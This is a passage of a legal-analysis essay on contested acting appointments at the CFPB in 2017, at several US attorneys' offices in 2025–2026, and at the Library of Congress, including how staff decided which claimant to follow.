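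Kelly also thought English's reading raised a constitutional problem. It would have let a departing director hand the bureau to anyone, with no say for the president or the Senate, and the president could then have removed that person only for cause. He could find no real precedent for this. The closest was the Federal Housing Finance Agency, where the president at least chooses the acting director from three deputies.

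The Supreme Court later held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that the president may remove the bureau's director without cause. Because the president could now dismiss an acting director at will, both Kelly's constitutional concern and English's appeal to the bureau's independence would carry less weight today. The ruling does not affect the argument from the text of the two statutes, and Kelly had said that his conclusion did not depend on the constitutional point.

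### How the staff's choice entered the case

Kelly found that English was unlikely to win and would not suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, but he did not make a final decision on who was right. English still had her job as deputy, and Mulvaney had said publicly that he was not considering firing her. She had also never worked as the undisputed acting director, so an order restoring the earlier position would not have given her the post. Kelly acknowledged that the bureau or others might be harmed if a court later found that Mulvaney had lacked authority, but English had to show harm to herself.

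The conduct of the bureau's employees was part of this argument. The government's lawyers, Readler, Shumate and colleagues (2017), told the court in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that Mulvaney had been running the bureau for weeks and that its staff, apart from English, had treated him as acting director. Removing him would therefore "radically upend the status quo". Kelly also noted that Mulvaney was running the bureau with the backing of its general counsel and senior managers. The division heads' agreement on a Sunday, before any judge had considered the case, thus helped to justify leaving Mulvaney in charge. It was not decisive, since Kelly wrote that English's weak legal case was enough to defeat her motion. In a closer case, it could matter a good deal which claimant the staff had followed in the first week.

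### What employees are known to have done

Most of the evidence about the staff comes from the government's side, chiefly a declaration by Kate Fulton that the government filed with its brief and the transcript of a press meeting that Mulvaney held on 4 December. English had good reason to dispute this evidence, but at a hearing in late December both sides agreed that the basic facts had not changed, so its outline is probably reliable.

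Bureau staff gave Mulvaney access to the building and the director's office on Monday morning. They sent him memos meant for the director, including requests for decisions, and followed his directives. Most of his meetings in the first week were with senior officials and their teams. The staff who managed the Civil Penalty Fund, which compensates victims of financial misconduct, went through its payments with him. The bureau's website listed him as acting director. McLeod and three other bureau lawyers appeared as counsel on the government's brief opposing the deputy director in court.

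English kept working, apparently in a different building from Mulvaney. She met congressional leaders as acting director and continued to use the title in emails to staff. Mulvaney emailed her asking her to stop and to carry out some of the deputy's usual duties. By 4 December she had not replied. English said she was also meeting bureau staff, but what they discussed is not known. Kelly's account of the facts contains no example of an employee carrying out an instruction English gave as acting director.

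Staff were more divided over Mulvaney than the government suggested when it claimed that everyone except English accepted him. In early December the *New York Times* reported that some employees, including a few top officials, had welcomed him, while others were "quietly resisting". One small group called itself "Dumbledore's Army", after the secret student resistance in the Harry Potter books. Townhall (2017) quoted the passage. Blutstein (2017), in *FOIA News*, reproduced the Daily Caller's summary of the same report, which said that employees were using encrypted messaging apps and that some conversations once held by phone or text had changed too. Blutstein's headline announced a request about this "resistance" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records.

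The reports do not establish that members of this group regarded English as the lawful director, and talking privately is not the same as carrying out her orders. The *Times* passage traces their opposition to Mulvaney's earlier hostility to the bureau and its mission, and does not mention doubts about whether he lawfully held the post. An employee can think a boss is bad for the agency and still accept that he is the boss. Hot Air's *This is how you got Trump* (2017) gave a different picture, describing the members as bureaucrats who had decided to hijack the bureau.

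### Why they seem to have followed Mulvaney

Employees left no record of their reasons, so these have to be inferred from the order of events. Legal advice most likely explains the senior leaders' decision. McLeod advised them orally, then in writing on Saturday, and they decided on Sunday. Her memo advised staff to "act consistently with the understanding" that Mulvaney was acting director, and Fulton's declaration described the leaders' agreement in much the same words. The similarity is suggestive but not conclusive, because the government filed the declaration in a lawsuit, and whoever drafted it may have had the memo to hand.

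McLeod's advice probably carried more weight than the Office of Legal Counsel's would have alone, because the Justice Department was backing the president's choice, while McLeod worked for the bureau and her conclusion went against the plan of the director who had just left. But the two opinions and the president's order all agreed, so we can't tell from this episode what the leaders would have done if McLeod had sided with English.

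The division heads decided to recognise Mulvaney on Sunday, the day before he arrived, so his control of the building cannot explain their decision and is better understood as a result of it. If they had agreed to recognise English instead, Monday morning might have gone differently. For staff further down, Mulvaney's presence in the director's office was probably important evidence. On Monday they found him at the director's desk and their own managers treating him as the director, and by Tuesday evening a judge had refused to remove him. Few of them would have needed to read the Vacancies Act to decide whose orders to follow.

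Fear is the hardest factor to assess. The *Times*, as quoted by Hot Air, described "intense anxiety" and said employees were examining every comment and memo from Mulvaney for hints about their future. Mulvaney had also asked staff to pass English's messages to the general counsel, which must have made them less comfortable staying in touch with her. But these reports date from early December, more than a week after the leaders had chosen which director to follow, so the fear they describe better explains the dissenters' secrecy than the choice of director. No employee is quoted as saying that they believed English was the lawful director but obeyed Mulvaney out of fear.

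The staff's near-unanimity is also not strong evidence that Mulvaney was the lawful director, because hundreds of people followed the same few managers, who had relied on the same lawyer.

### Doing nothing meant obeying Mulvaney

An employee who was unsure which claimant to follow, and so did as little as possible until a court ruled, would in effect have been doing what Mulvaney wanted. He had ordered what he called a "step-back-and-pause" on hiring and new rules, so setting aside a draft rule to avoid taking sides complied with his order. On his first day he also asked for all payments from the Civil Penalty Fund to be held until he could look into them.

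Carrying on as before also meant taking a side. Cordray had said that he chose English partly to "minimize operational disruption", so her side stood for continuity. The reports of her emails do not mention any order to ignore the freeze, but an employee who kept working on a new rule would have been defying Mulvaney and doing what English presumably wanted. Staff therefore could not handle work covered by the freeze without favouring one claimant. Much of the other work would presumably have been the same under either of them.

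Some of the effects of waiting were easy to undo. Within a week Mulvaney had reviewed the penalty fund with the staff who ran it and approved its allocations to victims. The pause was also much milder than a later acting director's 2025 stop-work order, which the plaintiffs who sued over it describe in *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Declarations* (2025). But a pause imposed by someone who wants an agency to do less can easily become its policy. In December Mulvaney told staff that he was bringing in six people from the Trump administration, The Intercept (2017) reported. By early January, before Kelly had ruled on the injunction, the temporary hiring freeze had become indefinite and the bureau was slowing down new rules, according to The Atlantic's *Mick Mulvaney Is quickly deregulating the financial industry* (2018). ProPublica later reported that the slowdown had reached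 enforcement. Mulvaney's team had asked the bureau's lawyers to prepare for a possible settlement with Navient, a large student-loan company that the bureau had sued under Cordray.

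## United States attorneys in 2025 and 2026: judges and the Justice Department choose different people

At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Leandra English asked a judge to decide between two claimants. In US attorneys' offices, judges have appointed one of the claimants, because Congress gave courts a part in filling the post. The Justice Department fired some of the people the judges chose and kept its own people in charge under new titles. By the end of August 2026, three federal appeals courts had ruled that those titles did not give anyone the authority to run an office.

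### Two laws for the same vacancy

The Vacancies Act covers US attorneys as it does other Senate-confirmed officers. Section 546 of title 28 of the U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General, and then the district's judges, fill a vacancy. The Attorney General can appoint almost anyone as interim US attorney whom the Senate has not already rejected for the post.

| Status | Who chooses | Who is eligible | How long |
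|---|---|---|---|
| Acting US attorney | Nobody, if the first assistant takes over; otherwise the president | The first assistant, another Senate-confirmed official or a senior Justice Department employee | Usually 210 days from the vacancy, longer while a nomination is pending |
| Interim US attorney | The Attorney General | Almost anyone | 120 days |
| Court-appointed US attorney | The district's judges | Section 546 sets no conditions | Until the vacancy is filled |

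In *USA v. Jackson*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Nevada office, Judge Eric Miller (2026) traced the federal courts' power to appoint interim US attorneys back to 1863. For more than a century only the courts could make these appointments. In 1986 Congress let the Attorney General make the first appointment but limited it to 120 days. Congress removed the limit in 2006 and restored it a year later.

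In November 1986 Samuel Alito, then a lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel and now a Supreme Court justice, advised the Justice Department that after the 120 days expire, "further interim appointments are to be made by the court". Attorney General Pamela Bondi acted on a different view in eastern Virginia. In September 2025, after an earlier interim appointment there had expired, she appointed Lindsey Halligan as interim U.S. attorney. Halligan obtained indictments of James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. A trial judge ruled that Halligan held the post unlawfully, and the government appealed.

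Section 541 of the same title makes every US attorney "subject to removal by the President", and the Justice Department takes this to include those appointed by judges. The president can therefore dismiss a US attorney on the same day a court appoints them, and neither section spells out who then leads the office.

### How interim US attorneys became first assistants

Alina Habba, a former personal lawyer to President Trump, became interim US attorney for New Jersey in March 2025. In July, as her 120-day interim term was ending, the district's judges declined to keep her and appointed Desiree Grace, the office's first assistant. The Justice Department fired Grace the same day. Grace said publicly that she was ready to serve under the judges' order, while the department insisted that Habba was still in charge. Habba then resigned as interim US attorney, and Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed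 her to Grace's former position. The department reasoned that the first assistant to a vacant office automatically becomes its acting head, even if she gets the job after the vacancy began.

In Nevada, criminal defendants rather than a rival US attorney brought the challenge, and their case produced a clear record of the same manoeuvre. Sigal Chattah's interim term began on 1 April 2025 and would have expired on 30 July. She resigned on 28 July, writing that she looked forward to "continuing to lead" the office. Bondi made her first assistant that day. Bondi also made her a "special attorney" who could conduct any legal proceeding in Nevada that a US attorney may conduct.

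Resigning two days early may have helped the department. Section 546 lets the district's judges appoint a U.S. attorney when a 120-day appointment expires, so the department could argue that an appointment ended by resignation had not expired.

John Sarcone, in northern New York, served his full 120-day term. When Carla Freedman left on 17 February 2025, her first assistant, Daniel Hanlon, automatically became acting US attorney. Bondi appointed Sarcone as interim US attorney from 17 March, and he replaced Hanlon. Counting both the first and last days, Sarcone's term ended on 14 July.

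That day the district's judges declined to appoint anyone. The Justice Department moved Hanlon to Deputy US Attorney and made Sarcone first assistant and special attorney from 15 July. Sarcone then told the district's chief judge that he was serving as acting US attorney "indefinitely", although his appointment papers mentioned 210 days. His subpoenas reached Letitia James's office on 5 August, 22 days after his interim term had ended.

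On 8 January 2026 Judge Lorna Schofield, whom the Second Circuit's chief judge had brought in from another district, ruled that Sarcone had not lawfully been acting US attorney when he obtained them. The northern New York judges, who had not used their power to appoint a US attorney in July, now chose Donald Kinsella. He was sworn in on 11 February, and the administration fired him within hours.

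For those few hours Kinsella had much the stronger claim. He had been appointed through the process Congress set for when an interim term ends, while a judge had already found Sarcone's claim to the acting title invalid. After the firing, probably no one lawfully held the office, even temporarily, because the Vacancies Act's time limit had run out in December and the president had sent the Senate no nominee. Unlike the bureau's employees, staff in northern New York thus faced a dispute in which neither claimant was the lawful head. The Attorney General, who supervises every US attorney's office, was still their lawful superior.

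### Can a first assistant named late take over?

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, was the first federal appeals court to rule on these arrangements. In December 2025 a three-judge panel unanimously found Habba's appointment unlawful, according to a Reuters report that SCOTUSblog summarised. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Chattah on 17 August 2026, and the Second Circuit ruled against Sarcone four days later. All three courts held that only the first assistant in place when the vacancy arises takes over automatically.

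Miller relied first on the Act's wording. It provides that if an officer leaves, "the first assistant" shall perform the duties, which suggests that one person takes over at one moment. The time limit also runs from the date of the vacancy. In Nevada the vacancy arose on 17 January 2025, and Chattah became first assistant 192 days later. Miller found nothing in the Act to suggest that an automatic succession could wait so long. He also counted the 210-day limit from January, although the extra time that a new president receives would have moved its start to April. The later start would not change the 192-day gap.

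Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for the Second Circuit, compared the rule to presidential succession. If the president dies, the vice president takes over. If there is no vice president at that moment, the Speaker of the House is next in line, and nobody would think that a vice president chosen months later had been entitled to the presidency all along.

The courts' strongest argument is that the government's reading would give a cabinet member more freedom than the president to choose an acting official. When the president wants someone other than the first assistant, the Act limits the choice to Senate-confirmed officials and experienced senior employees of the agency. On the government's reading, an Attorney General could avoid that limit by giving the title of first assistant to "almost anyone", as the Third Circuit put it. The problem would be widespread, because first assistants rarely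 need Senate approval. Miller counted more than 200 Senate-confirmed posts in the Justice Department and found only two whose first assistants also need Senate approval.

The government's lawyers, Sauer and colleagues, reply that the president's two options would still matter a lot. Deputies at most cabinet departments need Senate confirmation, so a president cannot simply install a new one. Trump used the two options 31 times on the first day of his second term. The lawyers also point out that when a departure is planned, an administration can easily get around the courts' rule by naming the person it prefers as first assistant one minute before the officer leaves.

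That criticism is fair, but it shows only that the rule has a gap. The rule still matters after an unexpected death or resignation, and it matters most after a change of president, when the outgoing administration's officials have already chosen the first assistants. Sauer and colleagues think a president most needs discretion at those times, because the remaining senior staff may oppose the new administration's policies.

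Years of practice also support the government's position. In 1999 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that only a person who was first assistant when the vacancy occurred could serve as acting head on that basis. In 2001 it reversed that advice, and Congress's auditors adopted the new position without any analysis of their own. Later administrations relied on it. Noel Francisco became Acting Solicitor General this way in 2017, as did four of his successors, under presidents of both parties.

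Miller called the evidence of this practice "profoundly underwhelming" because the government had offered him only three examples. In the New York case, the government listed 31 from the Justice Department alone, and the Second Circuit accepted that there were "numerous examples". Calabresi replied that a practice does not become lawful because nobody has challenged it, and noted that none of the examples dated from before 2001, when the office changed its advice.

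Judge Michael Park dissented from the Second Circuit's ruling. His main textual argument was that Congress changed the wording in 1998 from the departed officer's own first assistant ("his first assistant") to "the first assistant to the office", and that a later appointee has the same relationship to the office as an earlier one. Calabresi thought Congress was only removing a male pronoun and making the section's language consistent. Park found this implausible because an early draft had already removed the pronoun by referring to the first assistant "of such officer", and Congress then changed that wording too.

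Park also argued that "is otherwise unable to perform" describes a continuing condition. An officer can be ill one week and better the next, so the law must look beyond the first moment of absence. He then considered what would have happened if Hanlon had still been first assistant on 14 July, when Sarcone's interim term ended. If succession happens only at the moment of the vacancy, which was in February, Hanlon could not have taken over again in July. Yet the New York attorney general's lawyers conceded that he would have become acting US attorney.

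This is the hardest of Park's points for the other side to answer. One possible reply is that Hanlon had already succeeded in February and Sarcone's interim appointment only displaced him for 120 days. The courts did not need to settle the question because the department had moved Hanlon aside.

On balance, the three courts seem to have the better reading. Park is right that the Act does not mention a requirement to be in place beforehand, and the change in wording needs an explanation. But it is hard to believe that a Congress trying to stop presidents from bypassing the Senate meant to let a department head put almost anyone into an acting post. Park replies that Congress was compromising, and that the time limit and the bar on nominees still restrain the president. But both restraints apply only after the administration has chosen someone, so they do not limit whom it can choose.

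### Handing every duty to one person

The department also argued that even if Sarcone and Chattah were not acting US attorneys, Bondi had assigned all of a US attorney's work to them as special attorneys. This was close to the theory that the department had used since 1973 and that Congress rejected in 1998, except that the department no longer claimed that delegation made anyone an acting officer.

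The appeals courts saw only a difference in name between an acting officer and someone delegated the same work. The Second Circuit held that a person is an acting officer if he performs the functions and duties of the vacant office, whatever he calls himself. Bondi's delegation left Sarcone "indistinguishable from an acting officer", and it had no end date, so he could have led the office for a whole presidential term without the Senate considering him. Miller reached the same result in the Nevada case. He wrote that under the government's reading, the Act would only stop Chattah from using the title.

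The government answers that an acting officer has powers that a delegate lacks. For example, the head of the Civil Rights Division must personally certify some prosecutions unless a more senior official does so, and cannot delegate this duty. An acting head could certify these prosecutions, but someone with only delegated powers could not.

In northern New York, on the day Schofield disqualified Sarcone from the investigations of James, she also ruled that he could not obtain tax return information in an unrelated criminal case because he lacked authority, Newsday reported. Park cited this ruling as evidence that a delegate has less power than an acting officer. But the ruling also undercuts the government's claim that every duty of a US attorney can be delegated. The government had made that claim to the court in Nevada, and Miller used it against the government. If no duty is reserved for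 the office-holder, a person who receives every delegable duty receives the whole office.

The government has a better argument based on the Attorney General's own powers. By law, the Attorney General holds nearly all the functions of the department's other officers and directs all assistant US attorneys, the staff prosecutors who handle most cases. Sauer and colleagues argue that Bondi could have ordered every assistant in Nevada to report to Chattah even if the district had a Senate-confirmed US attorney. A standing order from 1985 also gives the Deputy Attorney General nearly all of the Attorney General's powers, including those of every US attorney, and nobody thinks this makes the deputy the acting US attorney for every district.

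One answer, though the courts did not put it quite this way, is that the Deputy Attorney General is a Senate-confirmed officer with a nationwide job and does not replace the missing head of a particular district. Bondi, by contrast, gave Chattah all the powers of one vacant office and no other evident role. Miller observed that under the department's own regulations, a first assistant's only function, as such, is to become acting US attorney when there is a vacancy.

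The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, sided with the government in *Arthrex* (2022). It allowed the Commissioner for Patents to use powers delegated from the vacant post of Patent Office director, reasoning that the Act restricts only duties that cannot be delegated. The other three courts declined to follow *Arthrex* because it relied on a definition of "function or duty" that applies only within its own section of the Act.

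None of the three appeals courts decided how much of a US attorney's authority may lawfully be delegated to one person. Calabresi suggested that the Attorney General could probably have given Sarcone a narrow delegation to conduct the investigations of James. Sarcone had signed for the subpoenas only as acting US attorney and had not relied on any delegation. The government's lawyers suggested, only half seriously, a delegation that left out the power to prosecute violations of the Federal Denture Act. Park asked whether the majority would object to one that left out a handful of cases.

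After Habba's defeat, the department divided the New Jersey US attorney's work among three officials, and a trial judge ruled in 2026 that this also violated the Act. Employees can therefore be sure only that, in the states covered by these three appeals courts, an order giving one person every power of a vacant office is unlawful. They have little guidance on orders that delegate less than that.

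### What prosecutors, defendants and judges did meanwhile

Assistant US attorneys in Nevada kept bringing charges. In the disputed cases, they signed the indictments themselves and listed Chattah in the signature block as "Acting United States Attorney". The trial judge, David Campbell, held that their power to prosecute came "not from the U.S. Attorney but from the Attorney General", so he let the indictments stand and disqualified only Chattah. In August 2025, the trial judge in New Jersey had seen no reason to disqualify assistants who worked directly under the Attorney General's authority.

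Line prosecutors were in a safer position than the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, because an assistant US attorney could keep working on the Attorney General's authority, whoever led the district office. Bureau employees who backed the wrong director would have had no undisputed superior within the agency. Prosecutors still could not safely obey the local head on everything. Campbell barred Chattah from supervising the defendants' cases, so a prosecutor on one of them needed a different supervisor.

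Court papers show that the department protected itself by filing appeal briefs in the names of its leaders, since such briefs do not depend on who lawfully heads the district. In the Nevada appeal, the government's listed lawyers included Bondi and Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as well as the local prosecutors. Chattah was listed as both "Acting United States Attorney" and "First Assistant United States Attorney". In the New York appeal, the government's lawyers appeared for Blanche, by then Acting Attorney General, and Sarcone was not listed.

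Defendants in Nevada asked the court to dismiss their indictments or, failing that, to disqualify Chattah and every assistant working under her. By September 2026 the government faced dozens of similar motions in the western states alone. In New Jersey, judges postponed criminal hearings in the summer of 2025 while Habba's authority was in doubt.

A court that may appoint one claimant to the office is badly placed to rule on the other. The northern New York judges stepped aside from the subpoena case because they had declined to appoint a US attorney when Sarcone's term expired. In Nevada, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge brought in Campbell from Arizona. An employee waiting for a ruling may therefore have to wait for a judge from elsewhere.

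Even a clear ruling did not necessarily change who ran an office. Schofield barred Sarcone only from the investigations of James. Bloomberg Law's *Trump, Letitia James Tee Off Over NY US Attorney* (2026) reported that he was still leading the office in May 2026, under a less important-sounding title. The orders in these cases took particular people off particular cases, although people sometimes describe them as "removing" a US attorney. An assistant working on a drug prosecution in Albany could not have cited a court order as a reason to refuse Sarcone's instructions about it.

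In New Jersey, Habba stepped down in December 2025 after the appeals court's ruling (Lee and Schonfeld 2025). By then judges had also found that the top prosecutors in Nevada, eastern Virginia and the California district that includes Los Angeles were serving unlawfully. When the department's three-person arrangement in New Jersey failed too, the judges again appointed a US attorney. The government had fired their previous choice on the day they made it, about eight months earlier, but this time it treated the new appointment as a reason not to take its defeat to the Supreme Court.

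The department has continued the practice elsewhere. Sauer and colleagues reported in September 2026 that first assistants appointed after the vacancy arose were leading 14 US attorneys' offices, about one in seven. Some claimed the acting title and others relied on delegated authority. Five of the offices were in the Ninth Circuit, which had just ruled against both claims.

### The petitions to the Supreme Court

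On 8 September 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Nevada ruling. It asked whether a first assistant named after the vacancy began can become the acting officer, and whether one person may receive all the delegable duties of a vacant office. Sauer and colleagues raised the same questions in a separate petition about Sarcone, but they wanted the Nevada case to go first because the grand jury behind Sarcone's subpoenas no longer exists. That could distract the justices with an argument about whether there is still anything to decide.

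Meanwhile, the lower courts have put parts of their rulings on hold. On 21 August the Ninth Circuit delayed its mandate, the order that returns a case to the trial court and puts the appeal ruling into effect there. On 11 September the Second Circuit also delayed its mandate, but it refused to lift Sarcone's disqualification from the James investigations while the government sought review.

The Nevada defendants filed their opposition on 2 November. At the end of November, the Supreme Court's docket for *United States v. Devonte Devon Jackson, et al* (2026) showed no decision, and the justices were due to consider the petition at their private conference on 4 December. The New York petition will probably have the same outcome as the Nevada one.

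If the Supreme Court declines to hear the Nevada case, the three appeals courts' rulings will stand in their own circuits, and the question will remain open in most of the country. The executive branch still follows the Office of Legal Counsel's 2001 opinion, which allows first assistants named after a vacancy begins to serve as acting officers. An assistant US attorney in Nevada who asks the department's lawyers whether Chattah may lead the office is therefore likely to get an answer that the Ninth Circuit has rejected.

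## Staff who refused the president's choice: the Library of Congress and other cases

Unlike the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, employees of the Library of Congress refused to follow the president's choice. In May 2025 they turned his appointees away at the door and instead followed the career deputy, who was still running the Library more than a year later. Officials at three small institutions also resisted outside appointees that spring, mostly with less success.

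### Five days in May 2025

President Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, shortly before 7 p.m. on Thursday, 8 May, with more than a year left in her ten-year term. The White House press secretary said Hayden had done "quite concerning things" in pursuit of diversity programmes, according to Roll Call's *Trump taps Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche as acting head*.

Her principal deputy, Robert Newlen, who had worked at the Library for more than forty years, became acting Librarian. Democracy Forward's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that he did so under the Library's own regulations, which rest on a power Congress gave the Librarian. At first nobody contested his position. Even if the Vacancies Act covered the Library, Newlen would probably have become acting Librarian automatically as first assistant.

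On Saturday a White House personnel official emailed Shira Perlmutter that her job as Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office, was over. A day earlier her office had released a draft report for Congress on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. Perlmutter alleges that the president fired her because he disagreed with the report.

Around 9 a.m. on Monday, 12 May, Brian Nieves and Paul Perkins, two Justice Department officials who worked for Todd Blanche, arrived at the Copyright Office. CNN (2025) reported that they carried a letter announcing Blanche's appointment as acting Librarian and an email naming Nieves as the Library's acting deputy and Perkins as acting Register.

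The office doors opened only with staff badges. The two men had printed papers, but the Library had received no advance notice or official confirmation, a person familiar with the events told Wired, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *U.S. Executive and Legislative Branches Battle at the LoC* (2025). Staff called the Capitol Police, who guard every entrance, and the Library's general counsel, Meg Williams. According to a *New York Times* report reposted as The Jackpot's *Trump Installs Top Justice Dept. Official at Library of Congress*, she told the men that they could not enter the Copyright Office, asked them to leave and walked them to the door. The men left willingly.

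Shortly before noon Newlen emailed all staff, calling himself acting Librarian in the subject line. He wrote that they might have read about a new acting Librarian, that Congress was discussing the matter with the White House, and that the Library had "not yet received direction from Congress about how to move forward". He did not argue that Blanche's appointment was void.

The email, though neutral in tone, left Newlen in charge until Congress answered. An executive agency in doubt about its leadership would ask the Justice Department, which had sent the two men. By waiting for Congress instead, Newlen treated the Library as part of the legislative branch, which was the point in dispute.

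It is unclear whether Congress ever gave a formal answer. On Monday the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said congressional leaders wanted to be sure that they were "following precedent and procedure". When a reporter asked him on Wednesday who was in charge of the Library, he said he wasn't sure anyone had determined that. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Trump clearly could dismiss a Librarian but acknowledged questions about how to fill the vacancy. Politico concluded that "quiet but firm resistance" from the two men had stalled the White House for the moment (excerpt reproduced in Price, 2025, *Todd Blanche, Deputy Attorney General Who Defended Trump in Hush Money Trial*).

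Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee the Library, were blunter, saying the president had no authority to appoint an acting Librarian. They and their colleagues also worried that whoever controls the Library might be able to read what lawmakers have asked its research service, which advises members of Congress in confidence. Morelle and five others asked the Library's inspector general to investigate whether the executive branch had already obtained such material.

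### Perlmutter goes to court

Newlen controlled the office and had no need to sue. Perlmutter sued on 22 May. She accepted that the president could fire the Librarian and that a Librarian could fire her, but argued that Blanche had never become acting Librarian, so no one with the authority to fire her had done so.

The case went to Timothy Kelly, the judge who had ruled against Leandra English in 2018. He ruled against Perlmutter too, on 28 May, 30 July and 20 August, each time because she had not shown irreparable harm. People who lose government jobs can usually recover their pay later. Any damage to the Copyright Office in the meantime would not be harm to her, and he thought the evidence of it speculative. Kelly did not decide whether Blanche's appointment was lawful, though he hinted that Perlmutter was wrong on that too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily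 Regains Job During Appeal*.

On 10 September 2025 a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court overruled the district judge by two votes to one. Its order in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025) bars Blanche, Perkins, two White House personnel officials and the Executive Office of the President from interfering with Perlmutter's work while her appeal continues.

Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, thought the circumstances were extraordinary enough to count as irreparable harm. If Perlmutter was right, the president had fired one of Congress's advisers for her advice, which Pan compared to "the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Pan also found that the dismissal was probably unlawful, because the Vacancies Act probably did not allow Blanche's appointment.

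Judge Justin Walker dissented without defending the dismissal. He relied on two Supreme Court orders from earlier that year, which had let the government keep fired officials out of their posts while they sued. In those orders, the Court assumed that an official might have been wrongly removed, but still found that the government would be harmed more if a fired official kept using executive power than the official would be by staying out of the post. Walker thought the Register plainly used executive power, since she makes rules and decides applications for copyright registration.

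The Library staff's conduct helped Perlmutter in the appeals court. She had sworn that, to her knowledge, no Library official recognised Blanche. Pan therefore treated her as still in office and reasoned that removing her would be disruptive, while an order in her favour would not. The government had made the same kind of argument in 2017 for Mick Mulvaney, whom his agency's staff had accepted. In both cases, the side that staff followed in the first days could later claim to be the status quo.

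Perlmutter's position was less settled than Pan's account suggests. In June 2025 her lawyers told Kelly that the administration's actions were preventing her from doing her duties. They also cited a news report that the office was issuing copyright certificates without a signature. The staff had kept Perkins out, but the office was not necessarily working normally under Perlmutter.

The government asked the Supreme Court to lift the order in October 2025. The justices waited until they had decided two other cases about the president's power to fire officials, and on 30 June 2026 they left the order in place without ruling on the merits. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, they had allowed presidents to remove members of agency boards despite laws that protect them. In *Trump v. Cook*, they had held that a governor of the Federal Reserve must get at least some process before being removed.

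Neither decision obviously settles the dispute at the Library. *Slaughter* is about whether the law can protect an official from removal by the president, and Perlmutter claims no such protection from a lawful Librarian. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, both sides had been asking Kelly's court for final judgment since September 2025, and both filed briefs there on the two rulings on 31 July 2026. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reported that in the autumn the administration again urged the appeals court to let it remove Perlmutter, arguing that the decision protecting the Federal Reserve governor did not help her. The last written arguments in that appeal were due on 30 October.

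### Is the Library an executive agency?

Both sides agree that the Library is neither an executive department nor a government corporation. The Vacancies Act can therefore cover it only as an independent establishment, which Congress defined as "an establishment in the executive branch".

The government makes its fullest case in the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (October 2025), which argues that the Library is in the executive branch, whatever its name, because it performs executive tasks. The Register issues copyright regulations with the Librarian's approval, rules on applications for registration, can seek fines from copyright owners who fail to deposit copies of their works, and takes part in meetings with foreign governments. The Librarian appoints the judges who set copyright royalty rates.

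History and precedent partly support the government. Presidents have always appointed the Librarian, and Andrew Jackson and Abraham Lincoln each removed one. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 2012 that the Library was "undoubtedly" a component of the executive branch, and in 2024 it said much the same about the Library's copyright work.

The government also warns that a win for Perlmutter would mean the Library belongs to Congress. Much of federal copyright law would then be unconstitutional, because Congress may not execute the laws itself. Perlmutter's own appointment would also be invalid, it argues, because the Constitution lets only certain officials appoint an officer like the Register, and the Librarian qualifies only as the head of an executive department.

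Perlmutter replied to the government in the Supreme Court that the case depends on whether Congress "decided to organize the Library as an 'Executive agency'", as SCOTUSblog summarised her argument, rather than on whether some of the Library's functions are executive under the Constitution. A court can treat the Library as executive when it decides whether copyright law is valid and still hold that the Act does not cover it. The government partly concedes this, since it accepts that Congress could have excluded the Library from the Act and argues only that Congress did not.

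Pan looked for evidence of Congress's decision elsewhere in the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Vacancies Act. About a dozen provisions there define "agency" to mean an "Executive agency" and, separately, the Library of Congress. Congress would have had no reason to add the Library if it were already an executive agency. Another provision lists the Library beside "independent establishment", and two other laws put it in the legislative branch. The D.C. Circuit had used the same method in 1995 to decide that the president's official household was not an independent establishment.

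The government replies that laws often repeat themselves, sometimes because Congress wants to be doubly sure. It also argues that Congress had a reason to name the Library when defining "agency" in other laws, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1985 that the Library is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The two laws that call the Library legislative define it that way only for their own parts of the U.S. Code. The government reads them as a sign that Congress says so expressly when it wants the Library treated as legislative.

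Perlmutter has the stronger argument. Congress might have written one redundant phrase by accident, but a dozen suggest a consistent practice, and the 1985 ruling cannot explain definitions that Congress wrote in the 1960s. Pan's opinion is weaker where she says that the Register probably has no "substantial" executive power, because making rules and deciding applications are ordinary executive work. But that point affects whether Perlmutter should keep her job during the lawsuit, not whether Blanche could become acting Librarian.

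The government's fallback argument is that if the president cannot name an acting Librarian, he must be able to fire the Register himself. Otherwise, it says, she would answer to nobody, and the Senate could keep her in place indefinitely by refusing to confirm a new Librarian. This worry has some force, since Pan wrote that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian may dismiss the Register, and there is none. Perlmutter's lawyers reply that the power to dismiss an officer normally belongs to whoever appoints her. They add that in 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let the president remove the Register, but it failed in the Senate.

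### Who is acting Librarian now

In practice, Newlen is the Acting Librarian. The Library called him that in a June 2026 press release, and a release from 22 September is indexed under his name, according to Newsroom America. No court has formally declared that he holds the office. The D.C. Circuit's order protects Perlmutter, and it helps Newlen only because two of the three judges thought Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful.

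Blanche's claim may have expired even under the government's own theory. The Library's vacancy began on 8 May 2025, too late for the extra time that a new president gets, so the Vacancies Act's 210 days ended on 3 December 2025 unless the president had sent the Senate a nominee. The expiry would not undo Perlmutter's dismissal if Blanche was entitled to carry it out in May, but an employee who received an order from him today would have little reason to obey it.

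Congress may settle the dispute by changing the law. In June 2026 the House passed a bill from Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, that would give Congress the power to appoint the Librarian. It would also move the choice of copyright chief from the Library to the president, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). Each side would get roughly what it has said it cares about most, with Congress controlling its library and the president controlling the copyright system.

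### Three smaller institutions in 2025

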